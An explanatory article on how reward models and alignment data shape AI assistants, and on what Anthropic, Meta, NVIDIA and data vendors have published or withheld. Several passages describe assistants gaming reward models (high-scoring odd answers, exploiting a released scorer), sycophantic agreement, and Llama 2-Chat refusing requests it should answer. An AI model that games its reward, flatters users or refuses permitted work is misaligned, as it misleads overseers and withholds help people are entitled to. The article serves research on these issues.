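# Open and proprietary alignment data, and the transparency of reward models in industry

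## What reward models and alignment data are, and which parts can be published

Developers train a large language model to act as an assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text. It can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. All later training is called post-training. It uses alignment data: prompts, example answers, comparisons between answers, ratings, written grading criteria and the instructions given to human labellers. Developers can use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

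Reward models and alignment data largely determine how long an assistant's answers are, when it refuses a request and how readily it agrees with a user who is wrong. Some organisations publish some or all of this material. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep theirs private, so outsiders can observe how a widely used assistant behaves but can't see the data and scores used to train it.

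### From example answers to reinforcement learning

The classic account of the pipeline is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into an assistant called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on this dataset to imitate the answers, a step developers call supervised fine-tuning.

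Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest assistant.

The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, for which no human wrote or ranked any answers. The assistant produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant moved away from its fine-tuned starting point. Without this penalty, training can push the assistant towards odd answers that the reward model scores highly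 by mistake. The whole procedure, including the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This small amount of data had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. Datasets have grown since. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on post-training, Nathan Lambert takes example figures from an open 2024 recipe: roughly a million prompts for fine-tuning, another million for preference training and between 10,000 and 100,000 for reinforcement learning.

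### How comparisons become a score

In Lambert's example of a comparison, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". A labeller marks the first as better, and the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer together form one item of preference data.

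To turn many such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts: adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. Training starts from a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

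loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

A reward model that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

A reward model's score can be no better than the human judgements it was trained on, and people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The team's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied the training data, and 70% of those made by other labellers.

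### A small bias, worked through

If raters compare answers that differ only in length and pick the longer one 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred. This requires exp(r_long − r_short) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(1.5), about 0.405.

The gap's effect on the model trained by reinforcement learning depends on β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the known result that the model that best balances score against penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The paper's default β is 0.1. At that value, a gap of 0.405 between two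 answers that began equally likely produces odds of exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Of the two, the longer answer now appears about 98% of the time.

A mild preference among raters has become a near-certainty in the model. With β at 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. With β at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the split would be 69 to 31. These figures assume perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates, but they show why a bias too weak to notice in the data can dominate the trained model's output.

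A reward model's ranking of answers is not enough to predict how an assistant trained with it will behave. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models can therefore agree on the better answer in every pair and still produce different assistants. An outsider who learns only how often a reward model picks the right answer has learned little about how strongly it affects the assistant's behaviour during training.

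*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or fragments of words) on a chat benchmark. An altered reward gave comparable or better gains in quality with almost no growth in length, so the extra text was largely unnecessary. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding length alone reproduces most of RLHF's improvement in chat.

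It is harder to settle whether raters err when they choose the longer answer. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of pairs, by the researchers' own construction of quality, so such data cannot show whether raters prefer length or substance. A reward model trained on it would also be unable to distinguish the two.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create another bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small open model with an openly available reward model and subtracted points for each additional token. Answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, while scores on a multiple-choice test stayed level. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the researchers could attribute the problems to it. They could make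 this comparison because they controlled the reward. A user with only the finished model would have seen short answers that were wrong more often, without being able to tell why.

### Rewards beyond the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It reverses the result above: if the best model multiplies starting probabilities by exp(r/β), then the probabilities of a trained model reveal the score that would have produced it. For an answer y to a prompt x,

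r(x, y) = β ln(trained probability of y / starting probability of y) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can put the remaining expression into the loss and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. A developer who uses DPO has no reward model to publish. The information a reward model would have contained is in the preference data, the starting model and β.

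A language model can also choose the better answer, which is called AI feedback. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Some pairs need no judge. In Lambert's example, a developer wants a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the letter condition and once without it, and records the poem written with the condition as chosen.

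A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading an answer. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, with or without a rubric. Small changes in the prompt's wording can affect its judgments. Rafailov and colleagues printed two prompts they used to have GPT-4 compare summaries. Both ask which summary better covers the most important points of a forum post. The second adds the condition "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and defines a good summary as precise and concise, which gives the judge a basis for marking down padding.

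Comparisons and rubrics can also rank answers in opposite ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse on the rubric's safety-critical criteria. Training on the comparisons will therefore produce a different medical assistant than training on the rubric.

Automatically checked rewards use a test instead of a rater's judgement. A program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, or runs code to see whether it works. For agents, the developer builds a simulated workspace, called an environment, that contains tasks and checks. These rewards do not depend on raters' preferences, but each check measures only what its author thought to test.

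A modern assistant may be trained on several of these signals together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal answers, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards based on correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published behavioural guidelines and whether users like the answer. According to the post, the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the resulting behaviour. The post followed an update in which, OpenAI believed, a new signal from user feedback had helped weaken the influence of the main reward signal.

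The earlier example shows how much the weighting of reward signals can matter. Suppose a second signal favours the shorter answer by 0.405, the same gap in the other direction. If the two signals have equal weight, they cancel and the answers stay at 50 to 50. If the second signal has half the weight and β stays at 0.1, the longer answer appears 88% of the time. Someone who had inspected both signals in full but did not know the weight could not predict the outcome, so "reward model transparency" now has to cover every reward signal and the weights between them.

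### Why the origin of the answers matters

Preference data also depends on where the answers came from. On-policy data compares answers from the model in training or a close relative of it. Reward models are most reliable on answers like those in their training data, but an assistant's answers change during training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI allowed for this by collecting more comparisons of answers from their current best model, which they could use to train a new reward model and then a new assistant. Most of their comparisons still used answers from the models fine-tuned in the first step.

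Lambert reports research in which RLHF worked better with on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, than with popular datasets that pool answers from many models. This makes a released dataset less useful to other developers. Comparisons between answers from one company's models are still good evidence of what its labellers rewarded, but they may work less well for training an unrelated model. To reproduce the original result, an outsider would also want the intermediate versions of the model or a way to collect new comparisons.

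### What a developer can publish, and to whom

A developer can release or withhold each part of the pipeline separately. In the table, "weights" means either the parameters of a model or the proportions in which a developer mixes several rewards.

| Part | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests used in each stage of training | See which subjects and languages training covers |
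| Labelling instructions | The rules and priorities given to labellers | Tell a deliberate policy from a labeller's habit |
| Comparisons | Pairs of answers with the recorded choices | Measure biases and train another reward model |
| Reward model weights | The parameters of the trained scorer | Score any answer, including ones its developer never tried |
| Rubrics and environments | Grading criteria, judge prompts, tasks and automatic checks | Look for criteria that reward the wrong thing and checks that a model can cheat |
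| Weights between signals | The proportions in which the rewards combine | Work out which signal prevails when two conflict |
| Training code | The software and its settings, including β | Repeat the training, given the other parts |

One part can seldom substitute for another. For instance, the comparisons alone do not determine the resulting reward model, because reward models also inherit leanings from the language model they start from, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Labelling instructions can provide information that the comparisons lack. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, a change that nobody could infer from a list of chosen and rejected answers.

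How a developer gives access matters as much as which part it shares. If it publishes the material, anyone can download and test it, subject to a licence. Under confidential access, selected outsiders such as auditors examine the material but accept limits on what they may copy or report, so the public relies on their findings. A developer can also describe what it did in prose without providing any material to examine. In its 2025 post, for example, OpenAI names kinds of reward signal and stresses their weighting, but doesn't give the weights, the data or the reward models. Developers also combine these forms, as OpenAI did when it described InstructGPT's training in prose and published labelling instructions alongside.

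Open weights, meaning that anyone can download the assistant's parameters, include none of the seven parts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model from Qwen2.5, a family with open weights, only the marker that opens a user's turn. It generated a programming question and a mathematics problem that looked like training samples, but the researchers could not confirm that they were. To check for actual matches, they used OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers had released the training data. Fully open models, which come with weights, data, code and recipe, allow that comparison.

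The researchers found that training data could be extracted from those models' weights. Some generated samples nearly matched real training examples, and a few from Open-Reasoner-Zero matched word for word. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted samples, it came close to the original on most benchmarks, though its score for following precise instructions fell from 66% to 50%. Outsiders can therefore recover some prompts and example answers from open weights. The experiment did not recover labelling instructions, rubrics or the relative weighting of different signals, and the researchers could tell recovered samples from invented ones only because the training data had been published.

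Developers have legitimate reasons both to publish reward models and alignment data and to withhold them. Outsiders can find a bias in a reward model only if they can examine it, and reproducing the work also requires the code and settings. But publishing may give up a competitive advantage. Lambert puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Barbero and colleagues call alignment data a significant competitive asset. Privacy limits what even a willing developer may release. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, and OpenAI filtered personal information out of the training prompts before using them. Release also raises security concerns. Christian and colleagues uncovered the biases of open reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies, and someone could run much the same search to find worthless answers with high scores.

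## Human preference data from Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA

Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have all paid people to compare answers from language models, but they differ in what they have published. In 2022 Anthropic released its comparisons but not the reward models and assistants it had trained on them. A year later Meta made its Llama 2 assistant available for anyone to download, but kept more than a million comparisons private and published a detailed description of them instead. NVIDIA has since released comparisons, reward models and assistants together.

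### Anthropic's comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. On the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. They also indicated how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

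Anthropic collected its data in three rounds. The first had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of answers from a model not yet trained with RLHF. In the second, workers compared answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several candidates, usually 16. This added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from assistants that Anthropic retrained roughly every week for five weeks.

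Anthropic recruited most of the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic kept the ones whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. It did not screen workers for agreement with its own judgements. When its researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, whereas the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

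Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both were public by July 2023, when Meta counted 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons. The release, known as HH-RLHF, did not include the assistants or the reward models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The paper also reproduces the labelling interface and parts of the instructions. Anthropic told workers to distrust any web link in an answer and never to reward a false claim, but Bai and colleagues observed that workers often preferred answers with broken links. Readers of the instructions can therefore attribute this preference in the comparisons to the workers rather than to Anthropic's policy.

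The paper also warns of a flaw in the harmlessness data. Workers always continued from the worse reply, so the conversations rarely showed an assistant handling a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to let conversations continue from the better reply.

Meta used Anthropic's comparisons in developing Llama 2, a commercial product. It trained its first reward models partly on public datasets while it was still collecting its own data, and the training data for the final safety reward model included all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

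Later researchers were less satisfied with HH-RLHF. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) cites tests in which reward models had to tell a good answer from a great one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HH-RLHF chose correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model exceeded 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, a much smaller NVIDIA dataset. NVIDIA has an interest in this comparison, but outsiders can repeat it because both datasets are public. HH-RLHF probably did worse partly because its answers came from older models that were weak by later standards.

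Anthropic does not seem to have released a comparable dataset since HH-RLHF. It trained new reward models on human feedback for *Constitutional AI* (2022), its next major paper on the subject. But NVIDIA compared nine open preference datasets in 2025, and HH-RLHF was the only one from Anthropic. That list was a selection, so it may have left out other Anthropic datasets. Lambert (2026) also names NVIDIA's datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences.

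### Early calls for openness

Bai and colleagues also gave broader reasons for publishing alignment data. They feared that AI would become less safe overall if companies treated alignment as a competitive advantage. They expected companies to cite users' privacy as a reason to keep the data secret, and proposed separating alignment data from commercial data to avoid this problem. They also suggested that an independent organisation could collect preferences, with more of society involved in deciding how.

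They were less convincing on risk. They wrote that language models can cause harm but that this concern did not seem to apply to alignment data. Yet the same paper points out that anyone who can train a harmless model can train a harmful one by flipping the sign of the score. Researchers had already done this by accident with GPT-2. Answers ranked by harmfulness are well suited to this, although misusing them would also require a capable model to train.

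Others soon asked companies to open the reward models too. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's success, argues that a free reward model would make aligning a new assistant much cheaper and faster, so developers would have less reason to skip the work. It adds that many more people could look for flaws while the stakes were still fairly low, and that the public could see whose values the models rewarded. The post also predicts that companies would stay competitive, because few others could afford to train the largest models. It suggests that open projects would attract ratings from experts whom no single company could assemble.

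Commenters objected that less careful developers might train too hard against a released reward model and end up with worse assistants. They also objected that people might write text to score well on the reward model, much as website owners tailor their pages to search engines. One commenter proposed publishing one reward model for training and keeping a second secret for testing.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment that bears on this proposal, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one of them and scored its answers with both. The scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. A secret second model can therefore help detect when an assistant is exploiting the public one. It would miss any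 bias the two models share, and shared biases are likely if both models were trained on comparisons from the same workers.

Lambert's *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (2023) makes the narrower request that OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company let researchers send answers to its reward model and see the scores, without handing over the weights. Lambert suggests that companies may not have offered this because they expected nobody to use it or feared that competitors would use it to copy their models. He finds the second reason unpersuasive because other developers were already training their own models on answers and rankings from GPT-4 and Claude.

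### Llama 2: a detailed description without the data

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it described its preference data more fully than Anthropic had. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in HH-RLHF. Meta collected them in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and add up to the reported total. In another table, which combines Meta's data with seven public datasets, the stated total is 1,577 lower than the sum of the rows. The difference is trivial, but a reader without the data cannot tell which number is wrong.

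Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Each new batch used the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat, which kept the data on-policy. In the safety comparisons, Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

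Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It also changed the training loss to use the strength of each preference:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

Here m is a margin that is larger for stronger preferences. In one version, m is 3 for a significantly better answer and 0 for a negligibly better one. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training continues to push the two scores apart. The margin improved accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63% on average for helpfulness and from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs with a significantly better answer.

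The paper also describes how Meta selected its annotators. Applicants took four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and Meta accepted those who agreed with its own team on more than 26. Another required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, including its views on sensitive topics. The data therefore comes from people who already judged answers as Meta's staff did, whereas Anthropic had left its workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves.

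Meta released the weights of the pretrained models and Llama 2-Chat in three sizes, along with code examples and a guide to responsible use. The paper's list of releases does not include the comparisons, the 27,540 example answers used for fine-tuning or either reward model, and the paper does not explain why. Users' privacy is not an obvious reason, since annotators wrote the prompts for the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues criticize the fine-tuning of closed assistants as "often not transparent or easily reproducible" and hope that Meta's openness will help others reproduce such models.

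Another developer can use Meta's description of its pipeline to build a similar one and plan its cost. For example, Meta reported that its reward models were still improving as it added data, so a smaller dataset would probably produce a less accurate model. Other researchers can also test a published method on their own data, as NVIDIA later did with Meta's loss function.

The description is much less useful for finding out why Llama 2-Chat behaves as it does. The answers that annotators compared grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Without the comparisons, nobody outside Meta can check whether annotators preferred longer answers or the later models simply wrote more. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant is sometimes too cautious and refuses requests it should answer. That could come from how Meta chose annotators, which pairs it excluded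 or the safety reward model, and an outsider can't separate these causes.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series comes closest to what the early advocates of openness asked for. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators from the contractor Scale AI first rated two answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose between them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a justification. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers. NVIDIA asked for three to five independent opinions on each task.

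To remove disagreement, NVIDIA then kept the three scores closest to each other for each task and averaged them. If those three were more than 2 points apart, it dropped the task. Given scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, it would keep −1, 2 and 3, then drop the task because they span 4 points. It also excluded from training every task whose average rounded to zero. These exclusions left 7,118 pairs.

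These filters greatly affect how reliable the data looks. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 without outliers and disputed tasks, and 0.878 without ties as well. The final figure therefore describes tasks that NVIDIA selected partly because people agreed on them. This suits reward model training, but a researcher studying where people's preferences differ would need the opinions that NVIDIA discarded.

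Because the same answers had both ratings and preferences, NVIDIA could compare reward models trained to predict the ratings with ones trained on the preferences using the Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the best rating model scored 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model scored 92.7, so neither method had a clear advantage.

NVIDIA also tested Meta's margin, which made no difference to the score when the Bradley-Terry model started from scratch. When NVIDIA instead multiplied the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, the score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. In the earlier example, where the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, a strength of 3 gives a loss of 0.38 instead of Meta's 1.31. NVIDIA's method counts a strong preference three times but does not require a minimum gap between the two answers' scores.

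NVIDIA combined the two approaches to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which it released with open weights. The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, just ahead of an open model that scored 93.8. GPT-4o scored 86.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2, but these were general assistants acting as judges, so their scores don't measure the private reward models that OpenAI and Anthropic used in training. NVIDIA also released an assistant trained with its reward model. The assistant scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark for chat assistants, and ranked first there on the same date.

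*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) followed in March 2025, with 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models. The comparisons cover general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied those who worked in English, and a second contractor, Translated, supplied the rest. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific tasks and work experience in software engineering for the programming tasks. On RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, reward models trained on the data reached 82.4%, about 10 points above the previous best.

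NVIDIA also published its annotators' guidelines, which can explain some of what a reward model learns. NVIDIA told annotators judging code to consider whether the code had enough comments. If a reward model trained on this data gives higher scores to heavily commented code, the guidelines are a likely cause.

NVIDIA's team also used the published details to question its own data. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, while Translated's more often called the answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues thought Scale AI might train its annotators to express stronger opinions, or that the multilingual prompts might be easier. Anyone can use the released comparisons to investigate this further. The difference between the contractors would be very hard to detect if NVIDIA had released only the trained reward model.

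Both datasets are licensed for commercial use as long as users credit the source. To make this possible, NVIDIA chose models whose terms allowed such a release, signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral to cover two of them, and replaced ChatGPT's answers in the earlier turns of conversations. Contracts with data suppliers can be another obstacle, since according to Lambert their default terms often forbid publication.

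### Why NVIDIA publishes, and what it released in 2026

NVIDIA's researchers say they publish to support research. Wang and colleagues describe good preference data with few commercial restrictions as critical for people who want to apply RLHF or develop new methods. The company's commercial position probably matters too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their assistants, so a competitor with better alignment data could take some of their customers. NVIDIA sells processors to companies that train and run models, and may sell more if open data allows more companies to do so. This is an inference from its business, and the HelpSteer papers do not give it as a reason.

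NVIDIA has continued to publish with Nemotron 3, its current family of models. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release all the weights, more than 10 trillion tokens of data and the training recipes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the paper on a smaller model in the family, describes a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. NVIDIA built it from a Qwen3 model by the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on HelpSteer3, on synthetic safety examples and on a commercially usable part of a public dataset of votes by users of the Arena website.

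The largest member, with 550 billion parameters, followed in June 2026. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the assistant, the generative reward model used for its RLHF, and a new collection of post-training datasets. Outsiders can therefore score any pair of answers with the reward model used to train a large current assistant, which is more than Lambert asked of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023.

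In September 2026, NVIDIA published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) along with two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra trained for olympiad mathematics. It also released the fine-tuning data, the problems used in reinforcement learning and the training recipe. These materials concern mathematical proofs, so they add little to what is publicly known about human preferences.

### Two claims about what remains closed

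Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Christian and colleagues claimed in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model. Readers can check both claims against the releases above.

| | Anthropic (2022) | Meta's Llama 2 (2023) | NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Published | Withheld | Published after filtering |
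| Labelling instructions | Partly published | Summarised | Published |
| Reward model | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Assistant's weights | Withheld | Published | Published |

Lambert's claim holds only if "fully open" covers everything that shaped the model. Otherwise NVIDIA's 2024 release would be a counterexample, and Lambert mentions the HelpSteer datasets in the same passage. NVIDIA built its reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained as an assistant on alignment data that NVIDIA could not publish. The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano also began as another company's finished model. Reward models inherit leanings from the models they start from, so the missing data makes it harder to trace where a bias came from.

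The public record also lacks on-policy preference data that outsiders can use with the model it was collected for. HelpSteer3 compares answers from 17 older models, not from Nemotron 3. Anthropic's last round compared answers from the assistants it was training, but outsiders cannot download them. Meta released its assistant but not the comparisons. Outsiders therefore cannot use any of these releases to follow an assistant through successive rounds of human feedback and retraining, the process that Touvron and colleagues describe for Llama 2.

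The claim by Christian and colleagues is too broad unless "major lab" excludes NVIDIA. NVIDIA had released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, built on its own model, in June 2024, and the higher-scoring reward model based on Llama 3.1 that October. The claim is more accurate for the companies behind the most widely used assistants, since neither Anthropic's 2022 release nor Meta's Llama 2 release included a reward model.

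## Data-labelling contractors: contracts, privacy and leaked instructions

Developers often buy human preference data from vendors, which recruit labellers, manage their work and deliver the results. Scale AI, one of the best known, supplied the English-language part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. A vendor's contract can determine whether anyone besides the buyer sees the data. Labellers read instructions that are not normally public, and some of what outsiders know about alignment data at closed companies comes from leaks by these workers or from vendors' mistakes.

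### How developers buy preference data

Lambert writes that buyers must first find a vendor willing to take the work. Vendors can organise only so many labellers, so they favour customers with large budgets or influential names, and newcomers may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win business. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

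The buyer and vendor then agree on long written instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases. For mathematics or programming, the buyer has to book labellers weeks ahead.

The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Both sides use the early batches to refine the task, and the buyer usually discards more data from these than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see its assistant improve. The schedule leaves little room for delay because the comparisons should use answers from the current model. A team that falls behind may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

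Lambert estimates that a smaller contract of this kind costs about $500,000. At $50 an hour, roughly what one OpenAI contractor reports earning, that would pay for at most 10,000 hours of work, or about 42 people working full time for six weeks, before subtracting the vendor's costs and profit. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model.

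Vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they have bought, sometimes in the fine print. Lambert doesn't explain why, but vendors have a commercial reason, since others can use a published dataset without paying for it. A university group or small company that wants to share the data has little bargaining power with a supplier that can choose its customers, and it may not notice the restriction until it already has the data.

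NVIDIA published data that Scale AI had supplied, which shows that a buyer can obtain terms that allow publication. But NVIDIA is a large customer, and it planned for publication when it chose which models' answers to use. A developer that decides later to publish its data may have to renegotiate or buy new data. Without access to the contract, outsiders can't tell whether a developer chose to withhold a dataset or had no right to publish it.

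The cost and effort of collecting human preference data also affect who owns it. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting it and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead, so a group that wants to publish everything may have no human data of its own to release.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The report drew on leaked internal documents and real user prompts. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames.

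International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, one of two later accounts of the investigation, reports that a contractor reads the conversation and a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier use of ChatGPT that can include their location. The contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. A developer can turn such ratings into comparisons by treating a higher-rated reply as the preferred one.

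The instructions call for less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that ChatGPT is allowed to say it found some information, but not to claim that it is a chef or knows what the user's experience is like. This is much more specific than OpenAI's 2025 account of its reward signals, which named broad categories such as helpfulness and safety.

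Contractors on Project Lily flag obvious mistakes but otherwise do not grade factual accuracy, so Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team does. If OpenAI trains a reward model on these ratings alone, that model will probably score tone more reliably than accuracy. Its effect on ChatGPT would depend on how much weight OpenAI gives it relative to signals for correctness. The leaked material does not identify the OpenAI model the contractors were helping to train, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the investigation. Outsiders therefore can't link an instruction to a change in a particular model.

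Project Lily's contractors judge replies to other people, which may help against flattery because they have less reason to reward it than a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. The labellers for Anthropic's 2022 dataset and for Llama 2 judged answers to prompts they had written themselves. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether someone else should do the judging, since people may favour answers that agree with them. In Project Lily, however, this means that a stranger has to read the user's conversation. OpenAI could avoid this by asking one contractor to invent prompts and another to rate the replies, but invented prompts would be a poorer guide to what people actually ask ChatGPT.

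OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review. After the story was published, OpenAI pointed to a help page, and Tom's Hardware found that the notice there was at least two years old.

OpenAI also states on a help page that authorised staff and service providers may access conversations to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It adds that it may send selected content to service providers for annotation. The company had therefore disclosed human review, but many users were probably unaware of it. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. In some of the chats, users had asked ChatGPT to keep their messages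 confidential.

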